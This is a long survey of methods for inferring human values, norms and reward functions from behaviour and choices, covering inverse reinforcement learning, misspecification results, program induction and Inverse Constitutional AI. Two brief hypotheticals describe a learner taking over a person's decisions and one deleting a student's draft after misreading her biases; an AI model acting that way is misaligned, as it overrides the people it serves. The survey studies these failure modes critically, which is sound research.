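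The steps Alice follows in deciding could show which explanation is right. If she calls when she calculates from the cards that she will probably win, she wants the money. If she calls when Bob's manner suggests that she will probably lose, she wants him to win. But even a learner that could look inside her head would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner. Watching her play other games would help someone who already makes ordinary assumptions about people, but the learner lacks those assumptions.

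Manipulation is equally ambiguous. If a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, a learner could conclude that she now wants it and is acting rationally, or that her values are unchanged and the advert has made her act against them. Both explanations fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine built to maximise an imperfectly rational person's reward would gain by taking over that person's decisions, even if it had inferred the reward function correctly. Their framework has no term for the person's interest in making their own choices.

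### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) defines these as assumptions about an agent's preferences, beliefs or biases that observation alone can't fully justify, such as "people usually mean what they say" or "forgetting about mud is a mistake". In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a learner would need only a few, perhaps in the form of labelled examples of biases.

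People constantly judge one another's mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share priors that go beyond simplicity. They also say that people don't learn these priors from observation. This is true of some of the priors, because a learner needs at least one normative assumption before it can learn anything about values from observation. But a child who starts with a few, such as trust in what others say, could learn many more.

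One way to supply such assumptions is to list the mistakes people make. Evans and colleagues built a program that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k at 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. If both payments come 30 days later, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the day comes she will prefer the $100. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one takes it into account when planning.

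In the main example of Evans and colleagues, an agent chooses between a vegetarian café and a chain of doughnut shops on three occasions. It eats doughnuts twice, and once reaches the café by a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, and has to treat the detour as random error. Their program explains the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, and gives a probability of 59 per cent that the agent prefers the café.

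Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. But if people had just counted meals, most would have thought the agent preferred the doughnuts. In another experiment, participants knew less about the agent, and they explained its route by a false belief or a simple preference more often than by temptation.

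The program gave every setting of its parameters the same prior probability within a fixed range, so it had no preference for simple explanations. Its normative assumptions were in the list of planners, which left out indifferent and contrary ones, and in the decision to count the undiscounted reward as what the agent really wants. Someone who thought people truly value whatever tempts them at the moment could use the same equations and conclude that the agent wants doughnuts.

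A list of biases can also mislead a learner when the true bias isn't on it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that could model only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

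### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small grids with rewarding and harmful squares. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also chose their moves with random noise. They used a neural network as the planner and fitted it to 8,000 demonstrations.

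To get round the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues made one assumption throughout, that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They then added one of two others. The first version of their method knew the true reward function for 7,000 of the tasks and could learn the planner from those. The second knew no reward functions, but started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the reward functions together. They scored each method by the reward an optimal agent would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function:

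| How the learner got its planner | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Assumed a noisily rational demonstrator | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned it with no such starting point | 3% |

The learner in the last row had the same data and network as the one above it, but no assumption that people are roughly rational. Yet it better predicted what demonstrators would do on new grids, which had different walls but the same rewards. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the learner that started from a near-optimal planner, and it also did better for each of the other 11 demonstrators. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest, a learner can become good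 at predicting behaviour and still be almost completely wrong about what the person wants.

When the demonstrator was optimal, the learned planners obtained about 87 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 98 per cent for an exact planner, because the network could plan only approximately. But the exact planner obtained only 9 per cent when the same demonstrator acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues suggest combining known human biases with some flexibility. Their demonstrators were all simulated, and real people probably don't plan in the same way in every task.

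*Human irrationality* (2021) separates the effect of a person's bias on reward inference from the effect of misunderstanding that bias. When a simulated robot knew which bias a person had, some biases made her reward function harder to infer and others made it easier. Wrongly assuming that she was noisily rational harmed inference far more than any of these differences. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that she thinks the two are about equally good.

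### Small errors in the model of choice

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, when actions vary continuously, there can be a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the learner's model, but whose reward function the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

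The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. If the condition holds with strength c, then on average

squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of choice

Halving the error in the model then halves this limit. Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. The players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As the learner's model of the players improved, the error in its estimate of what they wanted fell steadily. But the learner only had to infer the position of the landing pad. The researchers had already specified that players wanted to land there, which is a strong normative assumption. The theorem also assumes that only one reward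 function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. If crossing a lawn has a reward of 0, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for going round it are numerically close, but they make opposite routes the better choice. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and at most 1. They prove that under noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error on this measure. In the lawn example, with β at 1, a walker goes round 50.25 per cent of the time with the first reward and 49.75 per cent with the second, so a mistake of half a percentage point about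 her behaviour can reverse the preference inferred from it.

Sending her the wrong way does little harm if she is nearly indifferent between the routes. It is more serious if she cares a great deal but chooses erratically, and her behaviour would look the same in either case.

Errors about how much people discount the future are harder to dismiss. Even a learner with the right planner can't distinguish reward functions that differ by what researchers call potential shaping. Give every place in the park a number Φ, and let the discount factor γ be the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Then add to the reward for each step

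γ × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

Over a whole walk, these additions cancel out except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting place, so they don't affect which route is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof that no amount of data from one environment can remove this ambiguity.

The additions cancel only if the learner uses the right discount factor. Suppose the walker's is 0.91 and the learner thinks it is 0.90. Each step then leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(next place) in the learner's calculation. Φ can be arbitrarily large. If it is 1,000 for some place, the remainder is 10, which could exceed every ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, so the inferred reward function is nearly unrelated to the true one. The same is true of any error about how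 actions change the world. In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give roughly the right answer.

The earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), also shows that a learner that assumes noisy rationality can be completely wrong about β and still rank all policies correctly. Such a learner will also identify the best policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. It fails with the woman because she makes the same mistake every time. If she went round on 60 per cent of wet days, the learner would correctly infer that she preferred to go round when it was wet.

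Seeing people in more varied environments solves only part of the problem. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, what a learner infers will carry over to new environments, even if it doesn't fully determine the reward function. This deals with potential shaping, but it assumes that the learner knows the planner. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that a learner can identify the exact preferences of someone who doesn't decide optimally, but the preference is a single trade-off between two kinds of error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any such result has to restrict how the person's decisions can go wrong.

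A learner could instead accept that it can't identify a single explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the models of the world, including rewards, that could underlie an agent's behaviour, and examines what the agent might do in new conditions under any of them. In the example of the woman on the lawn, the learner would keep open the possibility that she hates mud, and ask her before planning her route.

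A preference for simple reward functions can still help once the learner has a good enough model of the planner. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper considers a learner that looks for sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. If the true reward function is probably sparse, the learner's model of the planner needs to be reliable only for sparse reward functions. In the extreme case where a person wants only one thing, an error in the discount factor doesn't matter, because the best way to get it is the same however much she discounts the future, but the error does matter if she wants both to save two minutes now and to have clean shoes later.

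## Inferring programs from demonstrations

Even a learner with a good model of someone's planner has to choose among the reward functions that fit her behaviour. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes this choice with a prior. Usually the reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes walked and mud on shoes, and the prior covers the weights. Program induction keeps the likelihood but puts the prior over programs instead:

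P(program | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | program, planner) × P(program)

To calculate a program's likelihood, the learner runs the planner with the program's score as its objective and computes how probable the person's actual behaviour would be. The prior can come from a grammar, like the one for conditions on crossing the lawn.

Programs have an advantage over weights when what someone wants depends on what happened earlier. "Whoever opens the gate must close it" can be written as a short program. A weight on "the gate is open" can't express this rule, because a walker is at fault for an open gate only if she opened it.

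### What the program describes

A program can describe a reward, a specification that behaviour must satisfy, or the behaviour itself. Suppose a woman walking to the station goes round the lawn when the grass is wet, and doesn't know about a side gate that would save her five minutes.

| The program describes | Example | What a learner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | Lose 1 point per minute and 20 for crossing wet grass | Plan the best route, which uses the side gate |
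| A specification | Reach the station and never cross wet grass | Take any route that qualifies, including the side gate |
| Behaviour | If the grass is wet, turn left and follow the gravel; otherwise go straight on | Take the route she takes |

A learner can choose a better route than the walker's only if it has a reward or a specification, because these separate what she is trying to do from how she does it. A reward ranks all the routes. Under a specification, all routes that qualify are equally good, so the learner would have to add a preference for speed. The program for her behaviour has no standard for comparing routes, so a learner that follows it can at most leave out her random slips.

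To do better, the learner also needs a correct account of her mistakes. If it assumes that she knows every path in the park, it will conclude that she dislikes the side gate and avoid it on her behalf.

### Specifications and constraints

According to *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), Ramachandran and Amir cast inverse reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference in 2007. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning followed a year later, with a likelihood that assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond her average reward. The reward was at first a weighted sum of features, and other researchers extended the method to neural networks.

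Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wanted to learn rules about sequences of events. In their example, a robot on a grid already knows that it must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. Its operator also wants to add a rule that if the robot gets wet on a blue tile, it must dry off on a brown one before it recharges. The operator conveys this with five demonstrations.

The learner chooses among 930 specifications, which a grammar builds from the four tile colours and terms such as "always", "once" and "since". Let s be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy a specification, and q the probability that random moves would satisfy it. If s is at least q, then approximately

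P(specification | demonstrations) ∝ [(s/q)^s × ((1 − s)/(1 − q))^(1 − s)]ⁿ

If s is lower than q, the demonstrator did worse than chance, and the probability is zero. When every demonstration satisfies the specification, the expression reduces to (1/q)ⁿ. This is the size principle, with size measured by how often random moves satisfy the specification. With five satisfying demonstrations, a specification that random moves satisfy half the time gets a weight of 32, and one that they satisfy a tenth of the time gets 100,000. If one of the five demonstrations violates the stricter specification, its weight falls to about 910, still well above 32.

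The learner therefore favours demanding specifications and has no preference for short ones. Without some limit, it would choose "do exactly what happened in the demonstrations". The grammar rules this out by allowing at most four mentions of a colour. The bias towards simple rules comes from the list of candidates, as it does for the norms in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program.

The learner found exactly the rule the operator had in mind in about 95 seconds. It calculated q for only 172 of the candidates, because it could skip any specification broader than another one that the same demonstrations satisfied.

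Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also fitted a numerical reward, with weights for lava, recharging and being wet. An agent that maximised it stayed out of the lava on the original grid, but when they removed one recharging tile, the highest-scoring path went through the lava. This is a single constructed example, and a different discount factor would have avoided the problem. But it illustrates how adding two rewards lets a large bonus for recharging outweigh a penalty for lava, whereas a robot given two specifications joined with "and" completes the task only by satisfying both.

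*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later reduced the calculation time from exponential in the length of a demonstration to polynomial. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) replaced the fixed list of candidates with a search through finite automata, simple machines that move between a limited number of states as events occur. The automata still used a small set of basic concepts that the researchers had defined in advance.

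A reward machine is an automaton that also gives out rewards. For the robot, it would have a "dry" state and a "wet" state. Water would move it from dry to wet, a brown tile would move it back, and recharging would earn a reward only in the dry state. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) traces reward machines to 2018 and cites a 2022 method that infers them from expert demonstrations, as well as several methods that learn safety constraints. Constraint inference usually starts from a known goal and looks for restrictions that would explain why someone did not take the best route to it.

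A constraint is hard to tell from a strong dislike. If a walker is noisily rational with β = 1, loses 10 points by crossing the lawn, and is otherwise indifferent, she will cross about once in 22,000 times. A learner that sees her take a hundred detours can't tell whether she would never cross or would cross for something worth more than 10 points. If someone collapses on the lawn, a learner that inferred an absolute constraint will stay off it, while one that inferred a penalty may go and help. Constraints and specifications have the same form as a norm such as "never cross", but a learner that uses them still has to represent the exceptions.

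### Games as reward-producing programs

Fitting a prior over human goals requires a collection of goals that people have thought up. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) put online participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The study kept 98 games and translated each by hand into a small programming language.

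Each program lists events to look for and how many points they earn. The program for throwing a ball into a bin looks for a moment when the player holds a ball, then a period when the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it, then a moment when the ball is in the bin. To check the translations, Davidson and colleagues ran the programs on recordings of the participants. In 56 of the 98 cases, the inventor's own actions satisfied every part of the program, and in 86 they satisfied at least one part.

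The games shared many parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues counted 126 patterns, each made up of a condition and its timing. The five most common patterns accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, while half of the patterns appeared only once. A learner with a library could describe the common parts of a new game briefly, but would often also have to spell out something new.

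The grammar allows games that no participant proposed, such as ones about stacking balls, so Davidson and colleagues fitted a score for how human-like a game is. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each game by deleting a random part of the program and regenerating it from the grammar. They then adjusted the weights of dozens of features so that real games scored higher than damaged ones.

The features that counted most in a game's favour included how closely its sequences of symbols resembled those in the human games and what share of its conditions players had met in recorded play. Size mattered much less. Among the ten most favourable features, the only ones related to size indicated that a game needed little or no set-up before play. However, a damaged copy often kept most of the original program, so the two may have been too similar in length to tell apart that way.

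A search then looked for high-scoring games. It divided the possible games into 2,000 types according to the elements they contained, and kept the best game it found of each type. The human games covered 47 of these types. A hundred people rated a selection of games on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had produced them:

| Average rating | Human games | Generated games of the same types | Generated games of new types |
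|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Ratings of the human games and of the generated games of the same types did not differ significantly on any of the seven measures. This is only limited evidence that the two sets are alike, because the raters did not agree closely with one another, and GPT-4 had written the descriptions of all the games from the programs, which may have hidden some differences. Even the human games scored below the midpoint for being human-like. The lower ratings for new types suggest that the fitted score works well for goals like those it was fitted to but less well for unfamiliar ones.

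The score could serve as a prior for inferring what game someone is playing, but Davidson and colleagues left that for future work. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), participants invented 394 goals for a simpler game in which they launched a ball at a chosen power and angle. They demonstrated each goal with at least six shots.

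The learner had to pick the goal behind a set of shots from a list of two to eight candidates. There are only 36,000 possible shots (100 power levels times 360 angles), so it could simulate every one and score it under each candidate program. It then blurred the scores to give near misses some credit, and turned them into probabilities with the noisy-rationality formula. It chose the right goal more often than chance at every number of candidates and on every level. It used no prior over goals, so the result supports the likelihood, but combining the likelihood with a fitted prior remains untested.

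A prior over goals that suits one environment can also mislead a learner in another. In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv simulated an agent that chose its own goals by sampling from a grammar that favours symmetrical arrangements of shapes. Many of the goals it preferred were also the easiest to reach. Byers and colleagues attribute this to the rules of their simulated world, which made symmetrical arrangements easy to produce, and expect the grammar to fail under different rules.

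### GRACE: searching for reward code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for reward functions written in Python. The language model first reads a sample of recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, then writes an initial set of reward functions. GRACE repeatedly picks a function, favouring those with high fitness, and shows the language model the function's code and situations that the function scored badly. The language model writes a revised version, and GRACE keeps the fittest functions for the next round.

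For simulated robots, GRACE also trained an agent on the best reward function found so far. It added recordings of the agent to the examples that should score low, because they were likely to reveal cases that the function handled badly.

Fitness measures how well a reward function r separates the expert's states from the others:

fitness(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

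D(s) = e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + π)

Here π is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action taken, and D(s) acts as an estimate of the probability that state s came from the expert. The formula does not penalise long programs. A program that listed the expert's states and gave each a high reward would fit the training data as well as one that expressed the goal.

Any preference for simple rewards must therefore come from elsewhere, mainly from the kind of code the language model tends to write. Sapora and colleagues credit the model's prior knowledge for how few demonstrations GRACE needs. An explicit penalty for complexity would be easy to add. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) uses a similar search to find programs that detect events such as collisions in physics simulations, and its fitness score subtracts penalties for long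 or slow programs.

A simple length penalty may not favour the right reward. The published reward for setting a timer on an Android phone is about 220 lines long, but much of that code reads the time from the screen. In a language with a primitive for "the time on the timer", the goal would take a line or two. A penalty on total length would mostly depend on how hard the screen is to read.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated robots by training an agent on each inferred reward and measuring its return under the true one. They compared it with GAIL and AIRL, which train neural networks to tell the expert from the learner and derive a reward from the result:

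| Average return | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

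GRACE did better than GAIL with 10 demonstrations on every robot. But on Humanoid, both neural methods with 200 demonstrations did better than GRACE, so Sapora and colleagues overstate the result when they claim it matches or beats the baselines on all tasks. They suggest that the language model handled the long lists of numbers describing this robot's state poorly. The model, GPT-4o, is weak by current standards, so a newer one might well close the gap. On Walker, GRACE's returns varied so much between runs that its small leads over the 200-demonstration methods are weak evidence that it is better.

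The reward code for Hopper, a one-legged robot, shows that a reward can be readable without revealing a goal. Part of it adds points when the first two numbers in the robot's state are negative, with a comment that "expert states are typically negative". This describes the expert's data, but the expert may have been trying to achieve something quite different. A fitness score based only on high rewards for the expert's states will also favour rewarding the expert's consistent mistakes.

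GRACE performed best on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert demonstrations per task, agents trained on its rewards succeeded 92 per cent of the time in a test that combined the tasks. GAIL reached 31 per cent with 2,000 demonstrations per task, and agents trained on the true reward reached 95 per cent.

On some tasks, agents trained with GRACE's reward did much better than agents trained with the true reward. In a task that required opening a door in a given location, they succeeded every time with GRACE's reward and 39 per cent of the time with the true one. The true reward gives points only for success, while GRACE's rewards can also give partial credit for progress. These results don't show that GRACE can surpass its demonstrators, because the BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves the tasks optimally.

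When GRACE fails, it tends to infer too simple a rule, as a newcomer might. It often wrote a reward that ignored the order in a task that required opening two doors in sequence. In a task about moving two balls into different rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The examples gave it little reason to include the missing conditions. Sapora and colleagues say that a recording of the relevant mistake would easily correct such errors.

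Their choice of positive examples may have contributed. On BabyAI, they treated only the last state of each expert demonstration as rewarding, and two open doors look much the same whichever was opened first. Treating the end of a demonstration as its purpose is reasonable for "go to the red ball", but would be a bad assumption for norms about how to reach a goal, such as keeping off the grass.

GRACE also built up a library of functions. When it had to find one reward for many BabyAI tasks, it wrote plenty of new functions in the first ten generations and mostly reused existing ones after that. DreamCoder reuses code because this shortens the total description. Nothing in GRACE rewards shorter descriptions, so the reuse probably reflects how language models have learned to write code.

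### ROTE: programs that predict behaviour

Jha and colleagues infer a program for the behaviour itself, without inferring a reward. They argue that people often follow scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and that predicting someone's next step at a crossing doesn't require knowing where she is going. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write about 30 short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour observed so far, then weights them by Bayes' rule and combines their predictions.

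Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the alternatives, so a few wrong predictions don't eliminate a program. A program's prior is the product of the probabilities that the language model assigned to each successive token (a word or part of a word). This is similar to multiplying the probabilities of the choices in a grammar, and it usually makes longer programs less probable.

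If the average token has a probability of 0.8, another 100 tokens lower a program's log probability by about 32 bits. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each action that the longer program gets right and the shorter one gets wrong adds about 5.5 bits in the longer program's favour, so six such actions outweigh the extra length. The language model conditions on the behaviour when it assigns the token probabilities, so they are not strictly a prior and the same evidence counts twice.

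Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and had artificial agents and ten people act them out. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a person's behaviour and predicted the next five actions. ROTE predicted people's actions about as accurately as these observers did, although the observers had also seen three earlier recordings of the same player.

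ROTE did better than people on some repetitive scripts, such as going up and down, but people did better on goal-directed ones, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. When ROTE predicted human players' actions ten steps ahead, it was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the best language model asked for the actions directly. The players were acting out scripts on request, so everyday behaviour may be harder to predict.

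Programs have a clear advantage when the surroundings change, because a rule such as "turn right at the wall" works wherever the walls are, unlike a memorised sequence of moves. After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps in one layout, ROTE predicted its behaviour in a new layout better than the other methods did, without revising its programs.

Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the code had to follow the form of a finite state machine, another name for a finite automaton. They conclude that strict state machines suit scripted agents, while people call for looser code. The results for their main language model support only part of this:

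| Instructions to the language model | Scripted agents | People | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 48% | 30% | 54% |
| Moderate | 44% | 31% | 47% |
| Strict | 46% | 30% | 44% |

For scripted agents, strict state machines did about as well as looser code. For people, the differences were smaller than the standard errors, which were about two percentage points. The clearest difference was for the simulated household robots, where looser code was ten points more accurate. Language models controlled those robots, so this result is weak evidence about people.

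### What a predictive program reveals about norms and values

Even if a program correctly predicts that pedestrians will wait for the green light, we can't tell from it why they wait. They may be following a norm, avoiding traffic or acting out of habit. If the learner has observed only busy roads, the shortest accurate program will not include traffic as a condition, because traffic was always present. It will therefore predict that people also wait when the road is empty, which may be wrong.

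A program can also predict well for the wrong reasons. In one example from Jha and colleagues, the language model summarised a patrolling agent's movements as random exploration, though it correctly identified that the agent ignored the blocks. They accept that ROTE predicts only actions, and that nobody has yet tested whether the structure of its programs matches how people think about other minds.

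Behaviour programs can still provide evidence about norms if the learner has seen enough different situations. Suppose the best program for a walker is "if the keeper is here, go round the grass; otherwise, cross it". The condition suggests that sanctions keep her off the grass, but the learner can include that condition only if it has watched her both with and without the keeper there.

Comparing programs from different people would help too. If the programs for commuters, dog-walkers and children at play all contain the line "go round the lawn", library learning could find it, since storing it once would shorten every program. The shared line could be a norm or just a common habit, so the learner would still need to see how people respond when somebody walks across the lawn.

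Values are harder to recover this way. A program that models a woman who crosses a wet lawn every morning can predict exactly when she will get mud on her shoes, and even that she will look annoyed, but it doesn't show whether she cares more about keeping her shoes clean or saving time.

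## Language models as the prior over principles and norms

To learn what the woman on the wet lawn values, we could ask her to choose between arriving late with clean shoes and arriving on time with muddy ones. Companies that train language models collect many such comparisons, usually between two answers to the same question, and use them to predict what people will prefer in new cases. The usual method is to fit a neural network to the choices. A newer method uses a language model to state the reasons for the choices in words. The language model then becomes part of the prior, because the learner considers only the reasons the model generates.

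### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β set to 1, so only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B in eight comparisons out of ten, and B over C in seven out of ten. In the scores that make these choices most probable, A is 1.39 above B and B is 0.85 above C, so A is about 2.23 above C. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose A over C about 90 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

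To score new answers, developers train a neural network that reads an answer and outputs a number. They adjust its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The network contains no written criteria, so its inductive bias is implicit. This bias matters a great deal because real answers differ in so many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. She probably liked the small classes, and nobody would suppose it was because Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. But the standard model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

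Suppose a simple linear model learns from comparisons in which the preferred answer is always one unit politer and one unit longer than the other. With the usual penalty on large weights, the model gives politeness and length equal weight, so it scores a short polite answer and a long rude one equally. If length were encoded with numbers twice as large, the model would favour the rude answer, even if no developer intended that preference.

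### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction. They start with people's choices and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reconstruct them. Their method has five steps:

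1. Propose. A language model sees two answers and the one that a person chose. It suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". One of the two prompts asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt seldom produced rules of both kinds.
2. Cluster. An algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
3. Sample. The method keeps one rule from each group at random.
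4. Test. The language model applies each remaining rule to every comparison and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
5. Filter. The method drops rules that don't help, or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the comparisons. It keeps the few with the largest surplus of right verdicts over wrong ones.

Findeis and colleagues then gave the constitution to a language model and counted how many choices it reconstructed. For comparison, they asked the same model to pick the better answer without a constitution:

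| Choices to reconstruct | Model | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same choices reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices between AI answers | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| The same human choices reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
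| The same human choices reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 39% |

The first three rows each use 30 artificial choices, and the model had to reconstruct the same choices that the principles came from. The human choices are a harder test, with 65 used to find the principles and another 65 to check them. A constitution helped most when the choices went against the model's existing preferences. When they agreed, it made the model slightly less accurate, probably because a few lines are cruder than the model's own judgment. GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly follow the reversed human preferences, even with principles that GPT-4o had found and used successfully.

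The number of principles also mattered. For the invented tastes, which came from three rules, constitutions with one, three, five and ten principles reconstructed 52, 75, 87 and 90 per cent of the choices, so going beyond five added little. Three principles would have been enough if the method had found exactly the right three, but it doesn't always do so.

The language model's first guesses at people's reasons were poor, and much of the accuracy came from testing them against the data. When Findeis and colleagues filtered the guesses at random instead, accuracy fell from 87 to 52 per cent on the invented tastes and from 66 to 41 per cent on the reversed human choices.

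Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a compression of the choices, which is only loosely true. Recording 65 choices between two answers takes 65 bits, while five principles of ten words would take 250 bits at 5 bits a word. Getting 66 per cent of the choices right saves about 0.08 bits per choice, so the constitution would save more bits than it uses only after more than 3,000 choices. A learner that strictly minimised description length at 5 bits a word would have kept no principles. The constitutions nevertheless worked on new choices, which suggests that the right principles were much more probable in advance than their word count implies.

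Several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that people had those principles in mind. In three of six runs on the human choices, the constitution included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. On a larger set of comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, a rule to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 per cent of the choices it applied to. People may value detail or mistake length for quality, and the choices alone can't show which, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

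### What a language model finds simple

In Findeis and colleagues' method, a language model largely serves as the prior because it determines which principles are considered, though the method doesn't calculate a prior probability for each one. The model also interprets the principles, so a principle can use a word like "polite" without defining it.

*Unsupervised Language Acquisition* and *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explain that every language model implies a measure of description length, because it gives each sentence a probability. Suppose a model asked for a park rule writes "keep off the grass" one time in 50 and "keep off the grass on wet weekend mornings" one time in a million. The first rule takes about 5.6 bits and the second about 20. "Do not traverse the lawn" means the same as "keep off the grass" but might also take 20 bits, because few people talk like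 that. A careful learner would therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways to word a rule.

Under this measure, rules that people often state are short. "Do not be cruel" is short because the model has learned how people use "cruel", so the word works as a primitive. "Use an even number of commas" is easy to program, but it is long because a language model would rarely suggest it as a reason for a choice. This is probably a good bias for ordinary moral values, since people tend to have words for what they care about. It is less suitable for silly rules, or for influences on people's choices that they don't mention.

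The wording can also make a value look simpler than it is. A five-line constitution, like the Boston high school's rule to "be kind", is short only for a reader who already knows a great deal. If the description includes the knowledge stored in the language model, it is billions of numbers long.

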